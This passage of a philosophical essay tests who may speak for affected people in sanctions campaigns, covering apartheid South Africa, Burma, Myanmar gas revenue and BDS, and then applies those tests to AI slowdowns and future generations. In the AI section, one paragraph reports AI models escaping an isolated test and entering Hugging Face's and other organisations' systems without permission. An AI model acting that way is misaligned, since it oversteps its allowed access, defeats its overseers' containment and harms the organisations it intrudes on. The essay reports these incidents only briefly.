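- **Exposure.** Does the speaker live under the wrong? People who do are better witnesses to it, and on Kolers's theory of deference they are also the ones whom outsiders should follow.
- **Cost.** Will the speaker lose something if outsiders do as they are asked? A speaker who expects to lose a wage has a reason to be careful about the forecast, and can consent to at least one person's loss.
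- **Correction.** Can the people the speaker claims to speak for contradict, overrule or replace the speaker? Without this, the speaker may have good judgement but has little authority to decide for anyone.
- **Specificity.** Does the appeal name the measures it wants and the conditions for ending them? Outsiders cannot claim permission for something that nobody described.
- **Withdrawal.** Can the speaker or the group call off the pressure, and would outsiders hear them if they did? Consent that people cannot take back is worth much less, particularly when the effects turn out worse than they expected.

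The cost test matters most when a group cannot correct its spokesman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes two ways of keeping a representative faithful, as distinguished by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge. People can watch representatives closely and punish them for straying, or they can choose someone who already wants what they want. A group living under a police state may be unable to punish a spokesman, but it can still have some confidence in one who will lose his job along with everyone else, because his interests are close to the group's.

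No speaker has to pass every test, and the results do not add up to a score. A speaker may provide excellent evidence despite failing the correction test, and passing the exposure test does not necessarily give a speaker any authority.

### Tutu, the ANC and COSATU

| | Tutu | The banned ANC | COSATU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Yes | Yes for members at home; exiles had escaped some of it | Yes |
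| Cost | His salary was safe | Members at home could lose wages; exiles could not | Its members' own jobs |
| Correction | Critics could protest but not replace him | By exiles only, until 1990 | By voting delegates |
| Specificity | Clear conditions in 1985, less clear in 1986 | Comprehensive sanctions, with the main measures named | A list of measures, and terms for departing companies |
| Withdrawal | Free to change his mind | Asked for an end to economic sanctions in 1993 | Revised its policy in 1987, barred from advocating sanctions in 1988 |

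The weakness in Tutu's position as a spokesman is that the people he spoke for had little power to correct him. Churchgoers could leave, and Inkatha's magazine quoted a British newspaper report that enough Black and white conservatives had done so to put his diocese more than R200,000 in the red, South African History Online shows. A bishop may notice such departures, but they could not overrule his appeal for sanctions. Buthelezi's rally told Tutu to consult Black people before speaking for them, which is the first thing Salkin asks of an informal representative. The demand would have been fair from a less partisan crowd.

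The government was largely to blame for the ANC's failure on correction, so it is fairer to ask whether the movement consulted people as far as it safely could, and whether it submitted to their judgement once it was free to. It did submit to their judgement in April 1994, when it won nearly 63 per cent of the vote. Only 24 per cent of Orkin's respondents had named it as the party they supported in 1987, when saying so was risky. But the 1994 voters were choosing a government after economic sanctions had ended, so while their votes are good evidence that the ANC spoke for most South Africans about majority rule, they are poor evidence that South Africans had agreed to lose jobs for it.

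COSATU does best, and its delegates applied something like the correction test to other organisations. At their 1987 congress, they adopted a political policy that COSATU's allies should have a mass base and answer to democratic structures. An underground movement could hardly meet this standard in full. But the same congress adopted the Freedom Charter, the 1955 programme of the ANC and its allies, as a guiding document, so the delegates evidently did not think that a movement lost its standing by being banned.

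However, COSATU could speak only for its members. An investor could reasonably rely on it for the terms on which a unionised factory should close or change owners, but had much less guidance if the people at risk were farm workers or school-leavers looking for a first job.

### Burma: an elected leader and 50,000 garment jobs

Unlike Tutu and Tambo, Aung San Suu Kyi led a party that had won a national election. In May 1990, while the army held her under house arrest, her National League for Democracy (NLD) won about four-fifths of the seats in Burma's parliament. The army, which had renamed the country Myanmar the year before, refused to give up power. Through the 1990s she supported sanctions and asked foreign companies not to invest and tourists not to come.

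On 30 May 2003 a pro-government mob attacked Aung San Suu Kyi's convoy, and the army detained her again. Congress responded with the Burmese Freedom and Democracy Act, which banned imports from Burma starting that summer. Burma's garment industry had sold much of its output to the United States. In 2004 the State Department estimated that 50,000 to 60,000 garment workers, most of them young women, had lost their jobs.

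Suu Kyi easily passes the exposure test because she spent years in detention, though she had no factory wage to lose. Correction is more complicated. Her party's election victory gave her a better claim to decide for Burma than any speaker had in South Africa before 1994, but the election came before the import ban and was not about sanctions. A seamstress aged 22 in 2003, when the ban was imposed, had been nine at the time of the election. She also had no union to speak for her, since the government did not allow independent trade unions. The people the ban hurt most therefore had no way to tell the NLD or Congress that it was doing too much harm.

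Suu Kyi had supported economic pressure in general for years, but she was in detention and largely cut off from the outside world when Congress debated the ban. American politicians who cited her support were relying on her earlier statements.

The Act provided for withdrawal better than the 1986 American law imposing sanctions on South Africa. Congress had to renew the import ban each year, and the president could end the sanctions if a democratically elected Burmese government requested it and the country had met the Act's other conditions. The 1986 law gave Black South Africans no such role. But the garment workers needed a way to withdraw in 2003, and this one depended on a change of government that might take decades.

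In February 2011, three months after the army released Suu Kyi, the NLD published a review of the sanctions. It concluded that they had mainly affected the country's rulers and their business associates, and that bad government was to blame for everyone else's poverty. The party offered to discuss with Western governments when and how to change the sanctions. A state newspaper warned that Suu Kyi and the NLD would come to a tragic end if they carried on. Several ethnic minority parties, which had contested the 2010 election that the NLD boycotted, had already asked the West to lift sanctions.

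Salkin would want a movement to review the effects of its appeal, as the NLD did. But the NLD was judging its own policy, and a general finding about "the people" can easily leave out what happened to 50,000 seamstresses. An outside body that interviewed former garment workers would have been a much better check.

Suu Kyi supported the easing of sanctions in 2012, after she entered parliament. In September 2016, when she led the civilian government, she asked President Obama to lift most of the remaining sanctions, and he did so within a month. She could withdraw her appeal effectively because Washington had long treated her as the person to ask, but relying on her in this way was also dangerous. In 2019 she defended the army at the International Court of Justice against the charge that it had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, few of whom had been able to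 vote for or against her. Voters can authorize a leader to speak for them, but not for victims whom the state keeps off the electoral roll.

### Gas money after the coup

The army seized power again on 1 February 2021 and detained Suu Kyi. Within weeks a committee of members of parliament elected in November 2020 asked foreign oil and gas companies to stop paying the new military government. Many civil society groups made similar appeals. Gas exports brought in more than a billion dollars a year, much of it through the state-owned Myanma Oil and Gas Enterprise.

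These appeals do well on several tests. The politicians had won seats only months earlier, some were in hiding, and they had made one fairly precise request. Few people's wages depended directly on the gas revenue. The main risk to the public was that the fields also supplied power stations. The French company Total argued that shutting down production would cut off electricity to many people in Yangon and Thailand. Campaigners answered that the companies could keep the gas flowing and pay the money into protected accounts until an elected government returned.

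The elected politicians had asked Total and its American partner Chevron to stop the payments, but in January 2022 the companies announced that they would leave instead. The gas kept flowing, and Total's share of the Yadana field passed to the remaining partners in proportion to their holdings, which raised the state enterprise's stake from 15 per cent to nearly 22 per cent. COSATU had complained in 1987 that companies could leave South Africa in ways that increased their support for the regime, and Total's departure shows how that can happen even when a company gains nothing from it. A shareholder who had only pressed Total to leave could not truthfully say that the politicians wanted this result. The European Union came closer to the politicians' request in February 2022, when it imposed sanctions on the state enterprise itself.

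Myanmar's main trade union federation asked for much wider sanctions and wanted foreign clothing brands to leave. Other labour activists feared for the jobs of women who sewed for those brands. The appeal about gas revenue does not justify a clothing boycott, which would hurt different people. A clothing company would have to find out what its own workers and their unions wanted.

### The Palestinian call of 2005

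On 9 July 2005 more than 170 Palestinian organisations asked people abroad to boycott Israel, sell investments connected with it and press their governments for sanctions, as campaigners had done against South Africa. The signatories included trade unions, refugee networks, women's groups and professional associations. They wanted the pressure to continue until Israel ended its occupation of Arab lands and dismantled the barrier in the West Bank, gave full equality to its Palestinian citizens, and respected the right of Palestinian refugees to return to their homes. The campaign is usually called BDS, for boycott, divestment and sanctions.

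In December 2013 Mahmoud Abbas, the president of the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, was in South Africa for Mandela's memorial. He told reporters that Palestinians did not support a boycott of Israel, with which they had relations and mutual recognition. But he asked everyone to boycott goods from Israeli settlements in the occupied territories.

Supporters and critics of BDS interpret this disagreement in opposite ways. Critics point out that Abbas had won a presidential election in January 2005 and also chaired the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which Israel and the United Nations recognise as the representative of the Palestinian people. They argue that outsiders who boycott Israel in the name of Palestinians are overruling the Palestinians' leader in favour of unelected activists. Supporters reply that Abbas's four-year term ran out in 2009 and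 that Palestinians had not voted for a president again by the start of 2026. They add that he could not speak freely because his government depends on taxes that Israel collects and sometimes withholds. In January 2018 the PLO's Central Council endorsed BDS, which makes it harder to treat the dispute as one between the official leadership and everyone else.

Abbas and the 2005 signatories both pass on exposure. The signatories have the wider range, because they included groups of refugees and of Palestinian citizens of Israel, neither of whom the Palestinian Authority governs as such. On correction, Abbas's mandate from voters in the West Bank, Gaza and East Jerusalem expired long ago. The signatories' members could object within their own organisations, and a national committee now coordinates the campaign, but the Palestinian public has never voted on it. The figure of 170 organisations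 does not show how many people belong to them, or how many belong to several.

Abbas's appeal is easier to apply because a retailer can find out whether dates come from a settlement. The 2005 appeal set out its demands clearly but left outsiders to decide which boycotts to undertake, and its supporters have disagreed over how far to shun Israeli universities and artists. Critics also argue that the return of all the refugees and their descendants would end Israel's Jewish majority, so the pressure might continue until Israel ceased to exist as a Jewish state. Supporters answer that the demands rest on individual rights under international law and that the campaign takes no position on whether there should be one state or two. An outsider who would stop once Israel withdrew from the occupied territories has accepted only part of the appeal and should say so.

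The result of the cost test depends on the date. Before October 2023, more than 150,000 Palestinians from the West Bank worked in Israel or its settlements, usually for much higher wages than they could earn at home. Critics of the boycott often cited the drinks-machine maker SodaStream, which employed about 500 Palestinians at a factory in a West Bank settlement and moved production into Israel in 2015. Most of them lost their jobs. Campaigners claimed a victory, but the company denied that it moved because of the boycott. Palestinian union federations had signed the 2005 appeal, but the SodaStream workers did not necessarily agree with them, and some told journalists that they wanted to keep working there. Abbas's position would not have protected their jobs either, since he supported boycotting the settlements.

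After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, Israel suspended most work permits for Palestinians, and most of those workers had not returned by the start of 2026. This weakened the objection that Palestinians would lose their jobs in Israel under a boycott, since most of those jobs were already gone. A boycott could still put Israelis out of work, including Palestinian citizens of Israel. Palestinians cannot consent on behalf of Jewish Israelis, so supporters of the boycott have to justify their losses in some other way, for example as a proportionate means of ending a greater harm. Critics deny that the boycott is proportionate, and many consider it discriminatory.

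Outsiders have the strongest justification for acting on demands that the speakers share. Abbas and the 2005 signatories both supported a boycott of settlement goods, so an investor who avoids companies because of their business in the settlements can cite both. She can also cite a reason independent of any appeal. The International Court of Justice advised in July 2024 that Israel's presence in the occupied territories was unlawful and that states must not help to maintain it, though Israel rejected the opinion. An investor who avoids all Israeli companies is following the 2005 appeal and going against Abbas's statement, and she should explain why she preferred the appeal.

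### Hearing only the loudest

The sociologist Larry Ray uses the Palestinian case against Kolers, who thinks outsiders should defer to the oppressed about what to do. Ray objects that Kolers gives no moral standard for choosing among appeals, so outsiders end up heeding whoever is loudest. The oppressed rarely agree among themselves. Palestinians are divided between Fatah, Abbas's party, and its Islamist rival Hamas, and a supporter abroad cannot defer to both. Kolers himself compares a strong version of the boycott with a weaker one and settles on his own version, which Ray thinks involves the personal judgement that deference was supposed to replace. Ray adds that boycotting Israel requires very little sacrifice from most boycotters, whereas answering an appeal from Tibetans to boycott China might require a good deal. He suspects this difference affects which appeals people hear.

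Kolers has a partial answer. As Woods and Hobbs explain, he would follow the people whom a system treats most inequitably, since those at the top should always answer to those at the bottom. By this principle, an American in 1986 should have listened to Black South Africans before white businessmen, but she couldn't have used it to choose between a COSATU delegate and a cannery worker who feared the delegate's policy. Woods and Hobbs, who are sympathetic to deference, also leave open what allies should do when people with experience of an injustice disagree.

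Rubenstein's advice to campaigners has the same problem. If campaigners and a poor community still disagree about the community's interests after discussion, Rubenstein thinks democratic norms may oblige the campaigners to turn to groups that share more of their vision. This is sensible for a charity that runs clinics, because it then leaves the community that disagrees alone, but it would not work for sanctions. A campaigner who gave up on Inkatha's supporters and worked with COSATU instead would still be helping to impose sanctions that hurt both groups.

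The best reply to Ray is that choosing whom to heed is different from deciding what is good for the group. A court that decides which of two people is a child's lawful guardian does not also decide where the child goes to school. Similarly, an outsider can ask whether a speaker is exposed to the wrong, shares the burden and answers to anyone, without first asking whether the speaker agrees with her. She can use the five tests to check her own bias. If she would accept the verdict of a UDF rally but not of an Inkatha rally, or a bishop's word for sanctions but not a bishop's word against them, she is choosing speakers because they agree with her.

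Ray is still right that outsiders have to use personal judgement, because the tests can conflict, as they do between Suu Kyi, who had the votes, and the garment workers who bore the losses. Even under Kolers's theory, outsiders must decide which matters more for the question at hand. It seems reasonable to give an elected or representative movement more weight on the political aim, and the people who will lose their wages more weight on how much loss is bearable and who should be compensated. If the movement asks for a measure that those people clearly reject, its appeal does not give outsiders the right to impose it on them, though outsiders might still justify the measure by the much greater harm it would prevent.

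Applying the tests also means looking for speakers the outsider has not yet heard. Rubenstein (2024), in *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations*, notes that groups offering to "amplify" other people's voices still choose which voices to amplify, and that funding some local organisations encourages others to fit the funder's expectations. Powerful outsiders can hardly avoid this kind of influence if they get involved. She argues that staying out is not obviously better, because they may have helped to cause the problem. A pension fund with shares in a South African mine was already involved. Before voting, its trustees could at least have asked the miners' union what it wanted, and asked who in the mine's compound did not belong to the union.

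## Who bears the risk from AI, and who can speak for future people

A trustee who wanted to consult the victims of apartheid in 1986 knew roughly who they were and how to find them. The state had classified every one of them by race, and many of the miners lived in compounds and had a union. A trustee who worries about artificial intelligence today has no list of potential victims. She most fears that AI systems will kill people on a huge scale, because somebody misuses them or because nobody can control them, and such a catastrophe could reach anyone, including her.

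Developers have already lost control of their systems in small ways. In the Indian opinion piece *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, MK (2026) recounts that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped an isolated test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, another AI company, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems without permission. These incidents show that containment sometimes fails, but they are much weaker evidence that a failure would kill anyone.

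### Who suffers, who pays and who decides

| | Who suffers the wrong | Who pays for the remedy | Who decides on the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartheid | Black South Africans | Black workers and job-seekers, and some white owners | Foreign investors and governments, at the request of some Black organisations |
| AI catastrophe in the near future | Everyone alive | Investors, and people who would have gained from faster AI | Investors, company executives and a few governments |
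| AI harm to later generations | People not yet born | Mostly the living | The living |

Unlike foreigners who supported sanctions on behalf of other people, COSATU's delegates were defending themselves. An investor who sells her shares in an AI company because she fears a catastrophe is in a somewhat similar position, since the catastrophe would kill her, her pensioners and their children along with everyone else. She can answer the paternalism objection by saying that she is judging her own good. Like a passenger who tells a reckless driver to slow down, she does not first need an appeal from the others at risk.

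But self-defence justifies only a small part of what she does. Suppose her fund's campaign lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, which would be a very large effect for a pension fund. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average. If the fund has 100,000 members, their share would be a tenth of one life. Almost all the good and harm she does affects strangers.

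Self-defence also mainly permits harm to whoever poses the threat. An AI company can hardly complain if someone it endangers takes her money elsewhere. But a patient waiting for a drug that the company's models might have helped to find is a bystander, and she needs some other justification for making him wait. Her objection to the company may be right even if acting on it harms him.

Executives who press ahead because they think a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is worth taking make that decision for everyone, including people who own no shares and will never use the product. The divestment campaigners of 1986 could at least quote Desmond Tutu, a Black South African who called for sanctions. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the United Nations in September 2026 that AI would affect every state and that every state should therefore have a chance to shape the rules, as Jahangir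 and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*. Her argument counts against both a reckless launch and a slowdown that a few rich countries arrange among themselves.

### People who would lose if AI slowed down

Patients have the most serious complaint against a pause in AI research. A woman might have a 50 per cent chance of dying from an illness within five years, which research at full speed would cut to 40 per cent. A pause would delay the treatment but lower the chance of a catastrophe in those years from 3 per cent to 2. Her chance of surviving would be about 58 per cent at full speed (0.97 × 0.60) and 49 per cent with the pause (0.98 × 0.50). Her healthy grandson's chance would be about 97 per cent at full speed and 98 per cent with the pause. These figures are invented, but the situation is plausible. If she thinks only of herself, she should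 reject the pause, while her grandson should want it.

An investor who told this woman that the pause was for her own good would be wrong as well as paternalistic. Telling her that it was for her grandson's good would not be paternalistic, but he would owe her an explanation of why someone else's safety justifies her loss, just as campaigners owed one to any worker in Port Elizabeth who refused to give up a job. He could also try to reduce her loss, for instance by supporting limits on the most powerful general-purpose models while specialised medical research continues.

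How much justification he owes her depends on what he does. Selling shares to another buyer needs little here too, but a law or an industry-wide agreement that delayed the treatment everywhere would need a great deal.

Workers are harder to classify, because slower AI would leave some worse off and protect others. When a foreign boycott closed a cannery, by contrast, nobody who worked there gained a wage from it. In June 2026 Imre Juhász, Hungary's Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, told a conference in Baku that automation could make a person's job disappear overnight but that AI could also free people from dangerous and repetitive tasks, according to *Imre Juhász* (2026), an account by the news agency Report. A clerk might welcome a slowdown that a builder of data centres would oppose, so anyone speaking for workers about it has to say which ones.

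On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, which make these chatbots. Huamani (2026) describes the complaint in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, a report for the Associated Press. Six days before the suit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging the industry to slow down together so that safety work could improve. Leaders at the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers allege that this amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors and would reduce the value of what they pay for.

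This loss is small compared with that of Evalina Diko, who supported five relatives on her cannery wage. It also isn't clear that the subscribers want faster AI. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety. The lawsuit is good evidence that people will claim a loss from a coordinated slowdown, but it does little to show that customers would choose speed over safety.

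The subscribers' distinction between separate and joint restraint may leave little room for restraint. In their complaint, they cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees at several AI companies acknowledged intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. If those employees were right, a rule that permitted only separate slowdowns would produce very few of them.

The four plaintiffs want to sue on behalf of paying subscribers across the United States, so they too are claiming to speak for people who did not choose them. Before an American court certifies a class, a judge must find that the named plaintiffs can adequately protect the interests of the other members. In most lawsuits for damages, those members can also opt out, as a subscriber who would gladly accept a slower chatbot might do. South African farm workers had no similar protections when Tutu or Buthelezi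 spoke about their jobs.

### What poorer countries said in 2026

Several governments of poorer countries have warned that they might lose from attempts to restrain AI. Jahangir and Hendrix collected their statements from the UN General Assembly's meetings in September 2026. Nigeria went furthest. Its vice president, Kashim Shettima, delivering the president's speech, refused to surrender the country's technological future "to paranoia" and said AI could transform fields including healthcare, education and farming. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to pace the most advanced AI, but added, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." Bangladesh's prime minister asked for technology transfer and affordable access.

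Most of these speakers were objecting to exclusion, which is different from objecting to slower development. A clinic in Dhaka that cannot afford today's models would gain from cheap access to them, which companies could provide during a pause. It gains nothing when a company in San Francisco trains a better model a year sooner. The Democratic Republic of Congo backed a fund to help poorer countries build their own capacity. Paying into such a fund would be one way to compensate those countries for a slowdown, much as COSATU wanted companies to negotiate the terms on which they left.

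South Africa's government also wanted an African role in setting the rules, but its president was more cautious about the technology. On 13 September, Cyril Ramaphosa, who led the mineworkers' union during its 1987 strike, asked the BRICS group of large emerging economies to set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI, as Metelerkamp (2026) reports in *Ramaphosa Urges Caution On AI Advancements*. According to MK, the group's declaration promised access and safety but no restraint on the most advanced development. MK thought India should have asked for a temporary, verifiable pause, with independent evaluators inside the companies, arguing that countries without leading laboratories deserve a say before they absorb the disruption. But like Dar, he insisted that a pause must not become a way for American and Chinese companies to keep their lead.

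An investor in London therefore can't claim that poorer countries want a slowdown, nor can an AI executive claim that they oppose one. Each could quote a minister who agrees, but ministers have their own interests. Congo's prime minister linked AI to her country's cobalt, and a seller of minerals may want the industry to grow whatever the risk to everyone else. Even so, a foreigner who supports a slowdown and tells Nigerians that it will do them good is making a judgement that their government has publicly rejected. The paternalism objection applies to her nearly as strongly as it did in the debate over divestment. It applies less if she says that she fears for her own life too and asks what access they would want in exchange.

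### What future people would agree to

Dar and Shettima can at least object, but someone who will be born in 2090 cannot now consent to a risk, complain about it or dismiss a spokesman who gets her wishes wrong.

One way around this is to consider what such people would agree to if we could ask them. Doctors rely on this *hypothetical consent* when they operate on an unconscious stranger. John Rawls used a related idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he imagined people choosing principles for society without knowing which generation they belonged to. People in that position would presumably not let an early generation risk everyone's survival to get rich sooner, but they also would not want it to stay sick and poor for the sake of descendants who might be far richer.

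The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If I would have sold you my painting for £100 yesterday, you cannot simply take it today and leave the money. By the same reasoning, a claim that future people would accept a risk is really an argument that the risk is fair to them. The argument may be good, but those people have not waived any rights. A surgeon's guess about what an unconscious patient would accept is also easier to check than a guess about future people, since the patient will usually wake up and can say that the surgeon was wrong.

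In a 1999 article on the ethics of having children, Seana Shiffrin argued that we may presume people consent to a harm that saves them from a worse one, but not to a harm that brings only an extra benefit. A rescuer may therefore break someone's arm to pull them from a wreck. Shiffrin contrasted this with a rich man who can share his wealth with islanders only by dropping gold bars from an aeroplane. One bar breaks a man's arm, and although he ends up better off overall, Shiffrin thinks the donor was wrong to injure him without his agreement. On this view, developers could more easily justify a risk to future people if taking it helped rid the world of malaria than if it made everyone's entertainment cheaper.

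In a 2010 article on representing future generations, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a bias in democracy that he called presentism: the living make the laws, and they tend to favour themselves. He argued that the living should act as trustees of the democratic process, leaving their successors at least as able to govern themselves. One of his proposals was that governments publish "posterity impact statements" to justify decisions that would weaken this ability. He thought that appointing a few people to vote for future citizens would not cure presentism, because nobody knows what those citizens will want.

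Thompson's idea provides fairly definite guidance on AI that could kill everyone or let a small group hold power permanently, since either would end self-government for good. It provides much less guidance on a delayed medicine, because a generation that gets a cure ten years late has suffered a real loss but can still govern itself.

When someone leaves money to her grandchildren, she chooses the trustee and a court can remove him, but under Thompson's scheme the living appoint themselves. Self-appointment is tolerable for a duty to leave options open, but a campaigner who called himself a trustee would not gain the right to decide how much a sick woman should lose for people born in 2090.

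### The non-identity problem

All this assumes that there are particular future people whom we can treat better or worse. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), showed why this assumption is doubtful. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Any policy that changes how people work, travel and meet will change who has children with whom, and when. After a century or so, almost nobody alive would have existed without that policy.

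Parfit illustrated this with a choice of energy policies. A country buries nuclear waste where it is safe for several centuries, and its people live slightly better for the savings. Much later an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about the age of 40. The safer policy would have led to different marriages and different births, so these victims would never have been born. If their lives were worth living, the risky policy was not worse for them. The argument, step by step, is this:

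1. An act wrongs someone only if it makes that person worse off than she would otherwise have been.
2. Without the risky policy, the victims would not have existed.
3. Existing with a life worth living is not worse for them than never existing.
4. The risky policy therefore wronged none of them.

Most people find the conclusion unbelievable and look for the mistake in the first step. Some philosophers reply that the policy violated the victims' right not to die of radiation, whether or not it left them worse off overall. Parfit doubted that this was enough, because victims who were glad to be alive might waive the right if they knew the facts. He stopped looking for a victim and held instead that it is worse if the people who live have worse lives than the people who would have lived in their place.

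The same reasoning applies to a slowdown. Laws that delayed AI by ten years would change careers, cities and marriages, and so affect who is born, as would a decision to press ahead. Someone born in 2090 into a world damaged by careless AI development probably couldn't say that caution would have been better for her, because with caution she would probably never have been born. A spokesman for future people therefore can't treat them like the members of a union, whose identities don't depend on how the negotiations go.

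Someone who speaks for future people can represent whoever turns out to fill a certain role, such as the residents of Cardiff in 2090. Lawyers already do this. A trust can benefit grandchildren not yet born, and a court can appoint somebody to protect their interests. The non-identity problem defeats only the claim that future people have a complaint because we left them worse off than they would otherwise have been. It doesn't apply to the roughly 2 billion children already alive, many of whom could live to see 2090 and none of whom can vote.

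### Can extinction wrong people who never exist?

If AI killed everyone, no one would live in Cardiff in 2090. Philosophers disagree about whether this would wrong the people who might have lived.

R. M. Hare thought that possible people have interests we should count. He argued that most of us are glad we were born, so the golden rule gives us a reason to give others the same benefit. Jan Narveson disagreed, writing in 1973 that "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued in a 2017 article that human extinction could wrong people by killing them or by making their last years hopeless, but that someone who never exists has no standing to complain. That seems right about complaints. Hare's reasoning also has the awkward result that a couple who decide against having a happy child have let someone down.

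The loss of future generations may still matter. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone, and thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Johann Frick has argued that humanity is valuable for its own sake, so its survival matters even if extinction would deprive no possible person of anything. Neither argument depends on there being a victim who could consent or object. But a living patient can reasonably ask why her treatment should wait to protect a value that belongs to nobody.

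About 60 million people die each year. As a rough calculation, suppose that faster AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, so that each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by 6 million out of 8 billion, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. If AI would instead prevent five in six deaths, a one-year delay would mean 50 million more deaths and would have to lower the risk by about 0.6 percentage points, and a ten-year delay by about 6 points. An investor who expects only moderate benefits from AI can therefore support a short delay solely for the sake of people alive today. One who expects AI to defeat most disease would have to believe that delay greatly reduces the risk, or else give some weight to future people. The calculation treats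 every death as equally bad, although extinction would kill children who had most of their lives ahead of them.

### The commissioner in Wales

Some governments have appointed a *proxy* to speak for people who cannot speak for themselves. Wales created the best-known one, a commissioner, through the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. The commissioner's office says in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow*, an article for the post's tenth anniversary in 2026, that no other country has this statutory role. This is true only if Hungary's deputy ombudsman is not counted as having the same role.

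Welsh ministers appoint the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, so living politicians choose the person who is supposed to restrain them on behalf of the unborn. Derek Walker has held the post since 2023 and will serve until 2030. He can advise public bodies, carry out research, review how they apply the Act and make recommendations, according to his *Cymru Can* (2026), a briefing for the new Welsh government. Public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow a recommendation that comes from a formal review, unless they have a good reason not to or find an alternative. He cannot veto a law or stop a building project.

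His 2025 report contained 50 recommendations. According to the briefing, 89 per cent of the public bodies under the Act responded. They had adopted 22 per cent of the recommendations, accepted another 30 per cent, and accepted many others "in principle", which may mean very little. The figures come from his own office and do not show which changes would have happened without him. But they suggest that officials feel obliged to answer him, even if they often feel free to put off acting on his advice.

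In November 2026 Walker called for a pause on approving new AI data centres in Wales until the country had national guidance and safeguards, as Price (2026) reports in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*. CPRW, a Welsh countryside charity, supported him. Shipton (2026) describes the aim as a pause until there is a full assessment of the centres' combined effect on the environment, in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*.

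Walker's request is the closest existing thing to an appeal on behalf of future people, because he officially represents them and asked for a halt to part of the AI industry. An investor who shares his worry about the environment could cite it when she declines to finance a data centre near Cardiff. She could not cite it as a reason to divest from AI companies over catastrophic risk, because it concerned only buildings in Wales. A developer could satisfy it by moving the same computers to Texas, which would not make anyone safer from an AI system that escaped control.

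Walker also faces the conflict between people who will benefit later and people who need a wage now. When a critic of one of his reports stressed jobs, he told Nation.Cymru that growth can lift people out of poverty and provide much-needed work, but that growth at all costs may serve neither current nor future generations. A building worker who loses a contract because of the pause can at least vote against the ministers who agreed to it. In *Future generations don't have a vote*, Walker's office asked the Welsh parliament to set up a Committee for the Future, following examples in Finland and Lithuania, but only people alive at the time could vote its members out.

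### Hungary's ombudsman and the UN declaration

Hungary's first proxy for future people had more independence than the one it has now. Parliament created a separate commissioner for future generations in 2007 and filled the post the next year. He could investigate damage to the environment and tell those responsible for unlawful damage to stop. In 2012 a new constitution merged the country's ombudsmen into one office, and the proxy became a deputy to the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. Parliament still elects the deputy (Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, *Hungarian Parliament's Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, 2014), but the deputy can only propose that the Commissioner open an inquiry or go to the Constitutional Court.

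A deputy who depends on a superior is only as independent as that superior. Amnesty International Hungary's *Persisting Failure to Step Up for Human Rights* (2025) reports that the international body that assesses human rights institutions downgraded the Commissioner's office in 2022 for lacking independence. The assessment concerned the Commissioner, and the deputy may still have done good work. Krajnyák's *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights* (2023) credits the post with an outstanding role and an influence on environmental protection in Hungary.

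The deputy has been most active on the environment. Hungary's *General opinion of the Ombudsman for Future Generations* (2025) is about the smell from large livestock farms. It relies on an article of the constitution that obliges the state and everyone else to preserve natural resources for future generations. The article mentions soil, water, forests and biodiversity, so a deputy would have to interpret it very broadly to apply it to a language model. When the office took up AI in Baku in June 2026, Juhász, the Commissioner, spoke rather than the deputy, and his subject was people who have jobs today.

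The United Nations has no comparable official so far, but on 22 September 2024 its members adopted the Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The Declaration commits governments to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, but it is not binding, and it gives nobody the power to bring a complaint on behalf of future people. The Secretary-General had proposed a special envoy for future generations, and the Welsh anniversary article still described the post as a proposal in 2026. The General Assembly is due to review the Declaration at a high-level meeting in its session that begins in 2028.

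Another annex to the Pact, the Global Digital Compact, has produced more on AI. In it, governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue about governing it. Jahangir and Hendrix note that by September 2026 the panel was preparing for its second in-person meeting, in Barbados, and governments had scheduled the second dialogue for New York in May 2027. These bodies of living experts and governments may well protect future people, but neither has a member whose job is to speak for them.

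### Tutu's second boycott

Future people have also had unofficial spokesmen, including Desmond Tutu. In April 2014, in *We Need an Apartheid-style Boycott to Save the Planet* (Tutu 2014), he asked the world to treat fossil fuel companies as it had treated apartheid South Africa. He objected to Keystone XL, a planned pipeline that would carry 830,000 barrels of oil a day from Canada to the United States. He urged universities, cities and cultural institutions to cut their ties with the fossil fuel industry, and everyone else to boycott events and sports teams it sponsored.

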